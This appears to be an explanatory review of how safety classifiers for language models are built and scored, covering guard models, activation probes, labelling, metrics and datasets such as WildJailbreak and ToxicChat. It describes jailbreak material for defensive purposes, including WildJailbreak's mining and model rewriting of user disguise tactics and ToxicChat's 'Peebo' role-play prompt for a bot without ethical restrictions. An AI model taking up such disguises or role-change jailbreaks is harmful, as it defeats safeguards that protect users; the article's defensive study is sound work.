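# Human-Labelled and Real-User Datasets for Training and Testing Language Model Safety Classifiers

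## What safety classifiers are and how their data is labelled

A safety classifier is a system that labels a prompt to a language model, or the model's answer, as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots train them to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get round this training. The companies therefore use classifiers as a second line of defence.

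A safety classifier can check the prompt alone before the model answers and block it, or check the prompt and answer together and withhold the answer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) notes that the answer adds context, so a classifier that passes a prompt on its own may flag it when it also receives the answer.

In either position, most classifiers have learned from examples labelled by a person or another model, and researchers test them on further labelled examples. A classifier's decisions therefore largely reflect its labellers' judgments about what is safe and unsafe.

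### Guard models and probes

A guard model is a separate language model, trained or instructed to classify prompts and answers for safety. A well-known early example is Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which Meta built by further training a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Its input contains a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's. It outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The verdict is the first token (the unit of text a model produces in one step), so the probability of "unsafe" at that position serves as a score between 0 and 1.

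A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the language model being protected. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes for every token at each of its layers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind trains one. Engineers run labelled texts through the protected model, save the activations from a layer near the middle, and fit a small function that should give a high score to harmful texts and a low one to harmless texts. In the simplest version the function is a weighted sum, averaged over the n tokens of the text:

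score = σ( (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ + b )

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, w and b are the weights and constant learned in training, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the system intervenes.

Probes are attractive because they add little computation. A guard model is a second language model that has to run on every message, whereas a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the number in the model they protect. But guard models need only text, so the same one can work with any chatbot, while a probe works only with the model whose activations it was fitted to. Some systems use both. Kramár and colleagues rely on the probe when its score is very high or very low and pass messages with intermediate scores to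 a language model. Google has put probes into its Gemini products, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes how Anthropic combines external classifiers with probes.

The two kinds differ little in their data, since both start from labelled text.

### Four choices behind a dataset

Four choices lie behind any such pile, and a phrase like "human data" tends to blur them.

The prompts in a safety dataset may come from real users, red-teamers, researchers or language models. Real users write to a working chatbot for their own purposes. Most of their messages are harmless, and the harmful ones may be slangy or half-finished. Red-teamers are asked to provoke unsafe answers. Researchers usually write prompts to cover a list of harms, and increasingly they have a language model do it. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 open safety datasets, found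 that about half were hand-written, mostly by the people who published them, and that very few consisted of natural conversations between users and models.

When a dataset includes answers, a language model has nearly always written them. The choice of model matters because a chatbot with strong safeguards refuses most harmful requests, which leaves a classifier few unsafe answers to learn from. Dataset builders therefore collect answers from models with weaker safeguards, or explicitly instruct a model to comply.

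A researcher, a crowdworker, an in-house specialist or another model may assign the label. Sometimes nobody has looked at the individual example. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) combines four sources into one test, and human annotators labelled only one of them. In two others, every prompt counts as unsafe because its writers designed it to be. In the fourth, a prompt counts as unsafe if an automatic toxicity scorer gave it more than 0.5, so a classifier that disagrees with the label may only be disagreeing with another classifier.

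Finally, datasets differ in what the labellers judged. For a prompt label, they judge the user's message alone. For a response label, they judge the model's answer, read together with the prompt. For a preference comparison, they choose which of two answers is better, or which is more harmful. A comparison does not show whether either answer is harmful in itself, because both could be instructions for a burglary or both could be polite refusals.

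For Llama Guard's training data, Inan and colleagues took red-teamers' opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected. An internal version of Llama wrote new answers, some cooperating and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled 13,997 prompt-answer pairs, giving each prompt and each answer a separate verdict and category. Other datasets combine sources and labels differently. ToxicChat contains real user prompts that researchers labelled, while BeaverTails contains questions and answers that crowdworkers labelled.

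### One question, two labels

The choice of what to label causes the most confusion in practice. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another starts listing steps. The prompt label is "harmful" in both cases because the request is the same. The response label is "safe" for the refusal and "harmful" for the list of steps.

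If a classifier flags the exchange with the refusal, it has caught a harmful request according to the prompt label but raised a false alarm according to the response label. Both ways of scoring are valid, but their results are not interchangeable. Response labels also have to be collected again for every model that answers, while a prompt label stays fixed once given.

A safe prompt can also receive an unsafe answer. Inan and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to buy a tiger in America and is told to steal one from a zoo. They treat the question as safe and the answer as unsafe, under criminal planning. Their data has 6,769 unsafe prompts and 7,447 unsafe answers, so at least 678 safe prompts must have received an unsafe answer.

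In cases like the tiger, the label depends on the exact question the labeller is asked. Mishra and colleagues ask whether the response complies with a malicious intent, and the would-be tiger owner has shown none. A labeller who took that wording literally could label an answer safe when Llama Guard's guidelines make it unsafe. The same ambiguity affects guard models, and their instructions are meant to remove it. *SentGuard* (2026), which checks answers while the chatbot is still writing them, is instructed to judge only the current response, not the user's query.

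Some datasets also label whether the model refused, because a label for whether the response is safe cannot distinguish a helpful answer from a needless refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. A model that explains the command and one that says it cannot help with violence both respond safely, but only the first response is useful.

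### Scoring a classifier

Labels let a researcher count a classifier's errors. Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system flags the text. Each labelled example then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP) are harmful and flagged, false positives (FP) are harmless but flagged, false negatives (FN) are harmful but missed, and true negatives (TN) are harmless and passed. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) defines the standard measures as ratios of these counts.

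- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged examples that are harmful.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless examples that it flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), an average of precision and recall that is low if either of them is low.

If a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% is run on 1,000 prompts, 70 of them harmful, it flags 56 of the harmful prompts and 93 of the 930 harmless ones. Only 56 of its 149 flags are correct, a precision of 38%. If half of the 1,000 prompts were harmful, the same classifier's precision would be 89%.

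| | 70 harmful in 1,000 | 500 harmful in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 56 | 400 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 93 | 50 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 38% | 89% |
| F1 | 0.51 | 0.84 |

The classifier is the same in both columns, and only the mix of prompts has changed. If s is the share of harmful prompts, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

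precision = s·r / (s·r + (1 − s)·f)

and precision falls as s shrinks. F1 falls with it. So a lower F1 on one dataset than on another may mean that the second dataset is harder, or merely that it has fewer harmful prompts in it, and the F1 scores alone will not settle which.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem because it does not depend on the share of harmful prompts. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a random unsafe example scores as more unsafe than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

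AUROC can be high even when the top of the ranking is wrong. Suppose that, among the same 1,000 prompts, 20 harmless ones get the highest scores, followed by the 70 harmful ones and then the other 910 harmless ones. Each harmful prompt outranks 910 of the 930 harmless prompts, so AUROC is 0.98. But an operator who may flag at most 1% of harmless prompts, which here means nine, cannot catch any harmful ones, because a threshold low enough to flag a harmful prompt would also flag the 20 harmless prompts ranked above it.

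For this reason many researchers prefer recall at a fixed false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that the classifier flags no more than a given share of safe examples, such as 5% or 1%, and report the share of unsafe examples it still catches. In the example above, recall is zero at a 1% rate and 100% at a 5% rate. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning's Razor* that real services often need rates below 1%, because even a modest rate of false alarms blocks a great many innocent users. Harsh and colleagues instead rank guard models by recall, because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. They may be right about that, but recall alone is a poor guide, since a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Fixing the false-positive rate keeps the emphasis on recall and prevents a classifier from scoring well by flagging everything.

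The measure requires enough safe examples and a classifier that outputs a score. A false-positive rate cannot be calculated on a dataset in which every prompt is unsafe. With 100 safe examples, a 1% rate allows only one false alarm, so the result depends on one or two oddly scored prompts. A language model that returns only a verdict has no threshold to adjust, so it gives one fixed pair of recall and false-positive rate.

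### Agreement between annotators

All these measures assume that the labels are correct. The usual check is to have two or more annotators label the same examples independently. Agreement is how often two annotators give the same label, and it can be misleadingly high when harmful examples are rare. For example, if a careful annotator finds 70 harmful prompts among 1,000 and another marks every prompt "safe" without reading any, the two still agree on 93% of the prompts.

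Kappa is agreement corrected for chance. Let a be the share of examples that the first annotator marks harmful and b the share that the second does. If both handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would agree with probability

pₑ = a·b + (1 − a)·(1 − b)

where the first term covers agreement on "harmful" and the second agreement on "safe". With pₒ for the agreement actually observed,

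κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the annotator who read nothing, a = 0 and b = 0.07, so pₑ and pₒ are both 0.93 and kappa is 0.

In a more realistic case, two annotators each mark 70 of the 1,000 prompts harmful, including 40 that both mark. They disagree on 60 prompts, so agreement is 94%. Chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87, so kappa is 0.54. If each had marked half of the prompts harmful and agreement were still 94%, kappa would be 0.88.

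Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, recommend measuring agreement on the rare class separately. Here it is 40 out of 70, or 57%. They point out that this figure equals the F1 score one annotator would get if the other's labels were treated as the truth. A classifier that scores 0.6 on labels of this kind therefore matches them about as well as a second annotator would.

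Westover, Westover and Westover (2024), in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, object that kappa's formula treats annotators as guessing on every example, whereas they recognise most cases and guess, if at all, on the hard ones. They argue that kappa is therefore too low when one class is rare. For this reason, some researchers also report a version that fixes chance agreement at one half, which for the two annotators above gives 0.88 instead of 0.54. With three or more annotators, researchers commonly use Fleiss's kappa, which averages agreement over all pairs. Comparing kappas across datasets requires caution, because a dataset of real traffic with few harmful messages will tend to have a lower kappa than a balanced one, even if its annotators were just as careful.

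## Synthetic harm sets: harmful prompts written by models

A synthetic harm set is a dataset in which a language model wrote most of the harmful prompts. Researchers make such sets because harmful messages are rare in ordinary traffic, and paying people to write them is slow and expensive. Researchers usually list kinds of harm, instruct a model to write prompts of each kind as well as harmless ones, and filter out the failures. Each prompt's label comes from the instruction used to generate it, and often nobody checks that the finished prompt fits the label.

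### Plain and disguised prompts

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 prompts with answers. Its makers, at the Allen Institute for AI and three universities, wanted to train chatbots to refuse, but the prompt labels suit classifiers as well. The prompts are of four types:

| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50,050 | 82,728 |
| Harmless | 50,050 | 78,706 |

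To create the plain harmful prompts, the researchers started with a list of 13 kinds of harm, including fraud, hate speech and false information. They collected five examples of each kind by hand and had GPT-4 write more. They then removed prompts that repeated the wording of others and used their own classifier to remove any that seemed harmless. GPT-4 also wrote the plain harmless prompts. Some use alarming words innocently, such as a question about exterminating pests at home. Others raise a sensitive subject for a legitimate purpose, such as asking how to share a film clip legally.

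The researchers based the disguised prompts on methods that real users had tried. They took conversations that an automatic filter had flagged in two large chat collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and had GPT-4 identify the ways people had disguised their requests, which gave about 5,700 distinct methods. GPT-4 and a second model, Mixtral, then rewrote the plain prompts, using two to seven of the 500 most common methods in each. The models rewrote the harmless prompts in the same way, so that a disguise alone would not reveal the label. The researchers ran their classifier again on the rewritten prompts and discarded any that had changed from harmful to harmless or from harmless to harmful.

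GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, refusing the harmful prompts and replying helpfully to the harmless ones. WildJailbreak therefore has labelled prompts of both classes but, by design, no examples of unsafe answers for a classifier to learn from.

The harmless half matters a great deal in training. When the researchers trained a chatbot on the harmful prompts alone, it refused 54.4% of new disguised harmless prompts. With all four types in the training data, it refused 1.6%. On XSTest, a manually annotated set of safe prompts containing alarming words, the same change lowered refusals only from 10.0% to 8.8%. XSTest has no disguised prompts, so there were fewer mistaken refusals to correct, but it is also the only one of the two tests created by a different process from the training data.

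Han, Rao and colleagues made the synthetic prompts in WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, in much the same way.

### Rules taken from policy documents

WildJailbreak uses its own list of harms, whereas *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from rules that companies, regulators and professional bodies had already published. Its dataset is called both GuardSet-X and PolyGuard, which is also the name of an unrelated multilingual guard model.

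A web-browsing program collected more than 150 policy documents in eight areas: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation such as the EU AI Act. A language model extracted every prohibition it could find. It then split compound rules into single ones, merged duplicates and sorted the resulting 1,000-plus rules into more than 400 categories.

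In finance, for example, the documents were five reports from bodies such as the US Treasury and the OECD. OpenAI's o4-mini read them two pages at a time and listed each misuse of a language model that the text implied, such as helping someone structure transactions to avoid reporting them. For each rule, o4-mini wrote five requests that break it and five that comply.

In other areas, Kang and colleagues used models with weak or no safeguards to write violations ranging from blatant to veiled. They also had a model turn each violation into a safe text with as few changes as possible, for instance by turning promotion of a practice into a warning about it. They recast examples as statements, questions and whole conversations. The finished set has over 100,000 examples, balanced between safe and unsafe.

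### A harmless counterpart for each harm

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two guard models and the 1.26 million prompts behind them. The makers planned the harmless prompts as carefully as the harmful ones. They first wrote a policy of 46 files, 29 on harms and 17 on ordinary harmless uses, and divided it into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists the innocent uses that people might confuse with it and the words the two share. Under arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", which a fire investigator would also use.

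A model then writes a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart together, on the same topic and in the same tone, so that only the intent differs. The pairs prevent a classifier from doing well just by reacting to a word like "accelerant", as it could if every training prompt containing that word were harmful. Both halves of a pair, along with all their translations and variants, always go into the same part of the dataset. Otherwise a classifier might be trained on the harmful half and tested on the harmless half, and its score would partly reflect familiarity with the topic.

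HaloGuard's set is 35% harmful prompts, 48% harmless prompts close to a particular harm, and 17% everyday requests. The model that wrote the prompts received examples from existing collections, including WildChat, as samples of style, so the data is not purely synthetic.

### What synthetic data offers

The strongest argument for having models write harmful prompts is coverage. A log of real conversations may contain thousands of insults but no requests for help with forging court evidence, whereas a model can write as many such requests as needed. Kang and colleagues ran 19 existing guard models on their data and found large differences between harms. On rules taken from Instagram's policies, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Some of that difference must come from the policies themselves, since a classifier that wasn't built to detect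 impersonation will miss it however well it works otherwise. The result is still useful to an operator who needs to enforce the rule.

The researcher also sets the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts. If 7% of real prompts are harmful, someone has to label over 14,000 of them to find 1,000 harmful ones, whereas a model can write 1,000 of each on request.

Synthetic prompts also carry less privacy risk because they don't quote real users. People tell chatbots about their health, employers and relatives, and a dataset of real conversations may expose them even after its publishers have removed the names. This advantage of synthetic prompts shrinks when the model writing them works from real prompts, as HaloGuard's did.

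Synthetic prompts are also cheaper to label. To check their classifier, WildJailbreak's makers paid crowdworkers a median of $16 to $20 an hour and got reliable labels for 3,091 prompts. That is about 1% of the number in WildJailbreak, whose labels came with the text at no extra cost.

When a prompt is written to fit a label, that label can be very specific. Each example in GuardSet-X is linked to the rule it breaks or respects, so researchers can see which rules a classifier misses. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless messages are also hard to find in real traffic, where the two kinds differ in many ways at once.

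### What can go wrong

Model-written prompts tend to sound alike. *HaloGuard 1.0* says they are usually too clean and uniform, which inflates a classifier's apparent accuracy and leaves a gap to real traffic. WildJailbreak's creators acknowledge that their disguised prompts do not fully resemble what users write, and they removed some examples with stock openings such as "Imagine".

A difference in style between the classes is a worse problem, because a classifier can learn the style. The counts of common three-word phrases in *WildTeaming at Scale* suggest this is a real risk. "How can I" occurs 7,466 times in the plain harmless prompts but at most 415 times in the plain harmful prompts, which are equally numerous. The harmful prompts more often demand that the model "provide me with" something. A classifier trained on these prompts could improve its accuracy by telling questions from demands,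 and it would then be poorly prepared for a real user who asks politely for something dangerous.

For an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated both the harmful and the safe prompt in each pair, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The smaller of the two released models still flags 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages, compared with 22.1% in English.

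The data also reflects what the writing model treats as harmful. WildJailbreak's harmful prompts include a request to diagnose the user's symptoms and say whether they amount to a psychotic disorder. Many people would call this request safe, and whether a chatbot should answer it is a question of policy. GPT-4 wrote the plain prompts and also supplied most of the labels used to train the classifier that filtered them, so its mistakes about what is harmful could pass through the filter. Grounding the prompts in published policies, as Kang and colleagues did, reduces the dependence on the model's judgement, though most of their policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

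Models also refuse to write or translate some harmful material, so the worst content may be the most likely to be missing. In HaloGuard's translations, refusals typically removed 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in a language, and more in languages that models handle badly. One refusal, in Swahili, ended up in the data as a harmless prompt.

A model told to write a harmful prompt may write a tame one, and a model told to write a safe prompt may leave real harm in it. Most dataset makers rely on another model to catch these failures. On 3,091 prompts with human labels, WildJailbreak's filter agreed with the annotators on 90% of the plain prompts and 81% of the disguised ones. The researchers had already left out prompts on which annotators could not agree. A prompt in WildJailbreak gets the wrong label only if the writing model and the filter both fail on it, so the 19% disagreement is not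 the share of disguised prompts with wrong labels.

The filter does subtler damage when it wrongly discards harmful prompts that are disguised well enough to fool it, or harmless prompts that merely look alarming. The remaining prompts lean towards cases that a fairly small classifier already gets right, so the hardest examples are most at risk of being lost. WildJailbreak checked its test prompts more carefully. At least three people confirmed that each disguised harmless prompt was harmless, and each disguised harmful prompt had got past at least one chatbot.

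### How much synthetic data a probe needs

A model can write any number of examples, so someone training a classifier has to decide how many are enough. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured how much synthetic data is needed for probes that detect whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction.

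Four language models wrote the training conversations in two versions, one from only a definition and an example, and the other with an added description of the kinds of conversation in the test. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of these conversations, repeating each size with eight random draws, and tested them on 14 held-out datasets with 6,462 conversations in total. Models had labelled the test data, and people checked some of the labels. The main results are for probes on Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. The table below shows the average AUROC over the four writing models when they received the detailed descriptions. The last column is for probes trained on data from the same sources as the test.

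| | 10 examples | 80 examples | 590 examples | Matching data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | at least 0.98 |
| Reply follows instruction | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

For the first two targets, 80 examples achieve nearly as much as 590. To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

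where A(n) is the AUROC after n examples, L the starting level, U the level that the curve approaches and k its steepness. At n = m the denominator is 2, so m is the number of examples that brings half of the total gain. The median m was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, and 164 for following instructions.

When Checkervarty trained probes only on conversations of the same kind as the test set, m was about 11 for following instructions and 7 for the other two targets. This small difference suggests that following instructions is not much harder to detect in itself. The targets differed more in how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked on the others. A probe trained on a single kind and tested on the rest had an AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instructions. When probes don't transfer well between kinds of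 conversation, the training set needs enough examples of each.

Checkervarty turns this into a rule of thumb. With K kinds of conversation and an AUROC of T when a probe moves from one kind to another, a mixed training set needs

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a set of one kind. If transfer is perfect, T is 1 and so is R. If it is no better than guessing, T is 0.5 and R equals K. For harmful replies, with four kinds and a T of 0.86, R comes to 1.8, close to the measured value of about two. For instructions the formula gives 3 and the measured value was about five. It was within a factor of two on eight of 13 test sets with generated data and 12 of 14 with real data, so it is good enough for planning a budget but not for much more.

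Despite these figures, HaloGuard may still benefit from its million prompts. A guard model has far more parameters to adjust than a probe, and HaloGuard is meant to cover thousands of subcategories in 46 languages. Even among probes, the one for harmful replies was still improving at 590 examples on two of the three smaller models Checkervarty tried.

The gap between the table's last two columns is more direct evidence of the quality of synthetic data. For harmful replies, the curve flattens near 0.89, although the same kind of probe can reach 0.98. Results were weakest on the one test set of four in which both the harmful and the harmless examples came from people's conversations with a chatbot. Increasing the number of synthetic examples from 80 to 590 raised the AUROC there only from 0.72 to 0.74. Across the three targets, prompts that a model had written after reading samples from a test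 set's own source raised the final level by up to 0.23, which supports HaloGuard's use of real prompts as examples of style. However, the matching real data came from the same sources as the test, and real conversations from another service might not have done as well.

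## ToxicChat: real user prompts labelled by researchers

Checkervarty's probes did worst on real chatbot conversations. ToxicChat consists entirely of prompts from such conversations, 10,166 in all. Lin, Wang and colleagues built it (*ToxicChat*, 2023) because earlier datasets of toxic language came mostly from social media, where people state their views outright. Chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic prompt can be polite. In one of their examples, the user asks for an IQ ranking of people by race and ends with thanks.

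### From a public demo to labelled prompts

The prompts come from the online demo of Vicuna, an early open chatbot made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The demo warned visitors that it collected their messages and might redistribute them. Lin and colleagues drew a random sample of the conversations held between 30 March and 12 April 2023 and kept only the user's first message from each. They dropped prompts of fewer than three words, removed the few that were not in English, and masked personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers.

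Four of the researchers labelled the prompts themselves because chat logs can contain private information that filters miss, and they did not want to show it to crowdworkers. They marked each prompt as toxic or not toxic. Their definition of toxicity comes from a 2019 project on offensive language in social media and covers offensiveness, sexism, hate speech and "some other undesired content". This is a looser standard than the numbered categories of a guard model like Llama Guard. The labels apply only to the prompts. The dataset includes Vicuna's answers, but nobody judged whether they were harmful.

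In a trial, all four researchers labelled the same 720 prompts and counted a prompt as toxic if at least three of them marked it so. After the trial, two people read each prompt, and the group discussed every disagreement until it agreed on a label. The researchers also had GPT-4 check the prompts marked non-toxic for toxic ones they had missed.

During the trial, the researchers noticed messages that contained little or nothing offensive but tried to trick the chatbot into dropping its restrictions. One user asked Vicuna to pretend to be "Peebo", a fictional bot with no ethical restrictions that can answer any question. The prompt contains no harmful request, but it sets up a later one. The researchers gave such prompts a separate jailbreak label. In the finished dataset, 7.10% of prompts (about 720) are toxic and 1.75% (about 180) are jailbreaks.

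### The prompts that nobody read

To avoid reading so many harmless prompts, the researchers scored prompts with Perspective, a widely used tool trained on user comments from sites such as Wikipedia. In the trial, no Perspective score cleanly separated toxic prompts from harmless ones, but prompts with very low scores were almost always harmless. The researchers therefore marked every prompt scoring below 10^−1.43 (about 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1) as non-toxic without reading it.

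In the first batch of 7,599 prompts, this rule determined the labels of 4,668 and left 2,931 for the researchers to read. They then labelled another 2,756 by hand and removed some prompts that were unsuitable for release. When they announced the dataset, Lin and colleagues reported that 5,634 of its 10,166 prompts have human labels. The other 45% are labelled "non-toxic" based on Perspective's score.

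The researchers estimated the rule's miss rate from the trial, in which it would have missed one toxic prompt out of 48. If the same rate holds for the first batch, about 11 toxic prompts there have the wrong label. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single miss. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate extends to about 11%, which would mean some 60 mislabelled prompts.

The kind of prompt the rule misses may matter more than the number. A tool trained on rude comments is most likely to give low scores to politely worded toxic requests, which are the prompts ToxicChat was meant to collect. If a classifier correctly flags one of them, the result will count as a false positive.

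### How far the researchers agreed

In the trial, the annotators agreed on 96.11% of the prompts, and 7.22% were toxic. With so few toxic prompts, most of that agreement could have arisen by chance. If each annotator marked about 7.22% of the prompts toxic, then

pₑ = 0.0722² + 0.9278² = 0.866

κ = (0.9611 − 0.866) / (1 − 0.866) = 0.71

So the annotators achieved about 71% of the agreement possible beyond chance, which is respectable for a judgement like this but much less impressive than 96%.

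If two annotators each mark 52 of 720 prompts toxic and disagree on 28 prompts, they agree that 38 are toxic. Those 38 are 73% of the prompts each annotator marked toxic, and 73% is also the F1 score of one annotator's labels against the other's.

These figures assume that 96.11% is the average agreement between pairs of annotators, which Lin and colleagues do not specify. It may instead be the share of prompts on which all four annotators gave the same label, since it matches 692 out of 720. In that case, any two of them agreed more than 96.11% of the time, and kappa is between 0.81 and 0.85. Either way, the figure describes the trial, in which annotators worked alone. The later labels should be more consistent because annotators discussed them, but nobody measured the improvement.

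### What the classifiers of 2023 missed

Lin and colleagues randomly split the dataset into training and test halves. They scored four existing tools and versions of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, that they had trained on different data. The scores cover only the human-read part of the test half. The last column of the table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that each classifier flagged as toxic. All figures are percentages.

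| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Jailbreaks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 2.7 | 90.9 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 11.7 | 84.3 | 20.6 | 10.5 |
| ToxDectRoberta | 22.4 | 75.9 | 34.6 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 77.3 | 6.3 | 11.6 | 60.5 |
| RoBERTa, six older datasets | 37.2 | 50.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| RoBERTa, ToxicChat | 68.7 | 75.9 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

These results are dated, since all four tools predate the guard models that companies use today, but they still show how a classifier fails on unfamiliar text. OpenAI's tool was usually right when it flagged a prompt, but it missed almost nine in ten toxic prompts. HateBERT, which its developers had trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, flagged far too many prompts. About 13% of the prompts in this part of the test were toxic, so flagging prompts at random would have been right twice as often as HateBERT was.

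Perspective's recall was 2.7% partly because the researchers used the recommended threshold of 0.7. In the trial, 47 of 48 toxic prompts had scored above 0.037, as had roughly a third of the harmless ones. The scores separated the two groups to some extent, but a threshold chosen for comment sections was much too high for chatbot prompts.

The paper's main evidence that real prompts are a separate domain is a comparison of two RoBERTa models. The one trained on six older datasets together had an F1 of 42.7, and the one trained on ToxicChat had 72.1. Part of this gap comes from the choice of older datasets. One was a collection of film reviews, and the model trained on it alone caught no toxic prompts. The best of the six was ConvAbuse, which comes from conversations with three earlier chatbots. A model trained on it alone reached 51.6, so adding the other five datasets probably lowered the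 score, although results varied a lot across its five training runs.

The model trained on ToxicChat also had an advantage because its training and test data came from the same two weeks, the same website and the same four labellers. Users often pasted in jailbreak texts they had found online, and a random split can put copies of one text in both the training and test sets. Some of the model's 83.5% on jailbreaks may therefore come from texts it had seen in training. Its overall F1 of 72.1 is close to the 73 that one annotator would have scored against another in the trial, if the 96.11% agreement was an average over pairs.

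Lin and colleagues expected Vicuna's answers to help identify toxic prompts, because an apology suggests that the prompt was toxic. A model given both the prompt and the answer scored 72.6, no better than a model given only the prompt, allowing for variation between runs. A model given only the answer scored 63.3. The lack of improvement is less surprising than they found it, since the label concerns the prompt, which contains everything the labellers judged.

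### One dataset, several tests

Papers that report "F1 on ToxicChat" often use different test sets. Some use the whole test half of 5,083 prompts, and others use only the part that people read. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the human-read part of a later release, version 0124, which has 2,853 prompts, 362 of them harmful. The other 2,230 prompts in the test half were all labelled harmless because Perspective gave them low scores.

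Their effect depends on the measure. Take a classifier that catches 80% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless prompts that people read but only 1% of the unread ones, which are easier:

| | Human-read part | Whole test half |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 290 of 362 | 290 of 362 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 249 of 2,491 | 271 of 4,721 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 5.7% |
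| Precision | 54% | 52% |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Adding the unread prompts nearly halves the false-positive rate, although the classifier has not changed. F1 cannot rise, because the added prompts can produce false positives but no true positives. It hardly changes in this example, but it would drop to 0.57 if the classifier flagged 5% of the unread prompts. AUROC normally rises. For example, if a harmful prompt scores higher than a human-read harmless prompt 90% of the time and higher than an unread prompt 99% of the time, AUROC is 0.90 on the human-read prompts and 0.94 on the full set.

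The whole test half is closer to the traffic a working service receives, but the human-read part has more trustworthy labels and leaves out prompts that an old scoring tool could already rule out.

Researchers also differ in how they use the jailbreak label. Some count a prompt as harmful only if it is labelled toxic. Hsu and colleagues count it as harmful if it has either label, so they also include any jailbreak prompt that is not labelled toxic.

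Suppose a test set has 340 toxic prompts and 20 that are jailbreaks but not toxic. Two classifiers each flag 372 prompts, 272 of them toxic. The first also flags all 20 non-toxic jailbreaks, and the second flags none. If only the toxicity label counts, both have an F1 of 0.76. If either label counts, the first rises to 0.80 and the second falls to 0.74. An operator who wants to block the Peebo jailbreak before the user asks Peebo anything has reason to prefer the first classifier, but one who wants to block only harmful requests does not.

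The two labels are also poorly suited to classifiers that judge the answer, which is partly why *CourtGuard* (2026) disputes some of the dataset's labels.

### Guard models on ToxicChat in 2026

Newer guard models still score low on ToxicChat, at least by F1. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports results for 15 guard models tested under the same set-up. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 0.30 on ToxicChat, and the larger, more recent Llama Guard 4 scored 0.26. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 0.18, compared with about 0.13 for flagging every prompt in the test half. The same three models scored between 0.71 and 0.76 on prompts from Aegis 2.0, another human-labelled dataset.

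It would be easy to conclude that real users defeat these models. Hsu and colleagues' results for Granite Guardian 3.3, a guard model from IBM, suggest a less dramatic explanation for much of the gap:

| Granite Guardian 3.3 | ToxicChat | AegisSafetyTest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts that are harmful | 13% | 65% |
| F1 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.92 |

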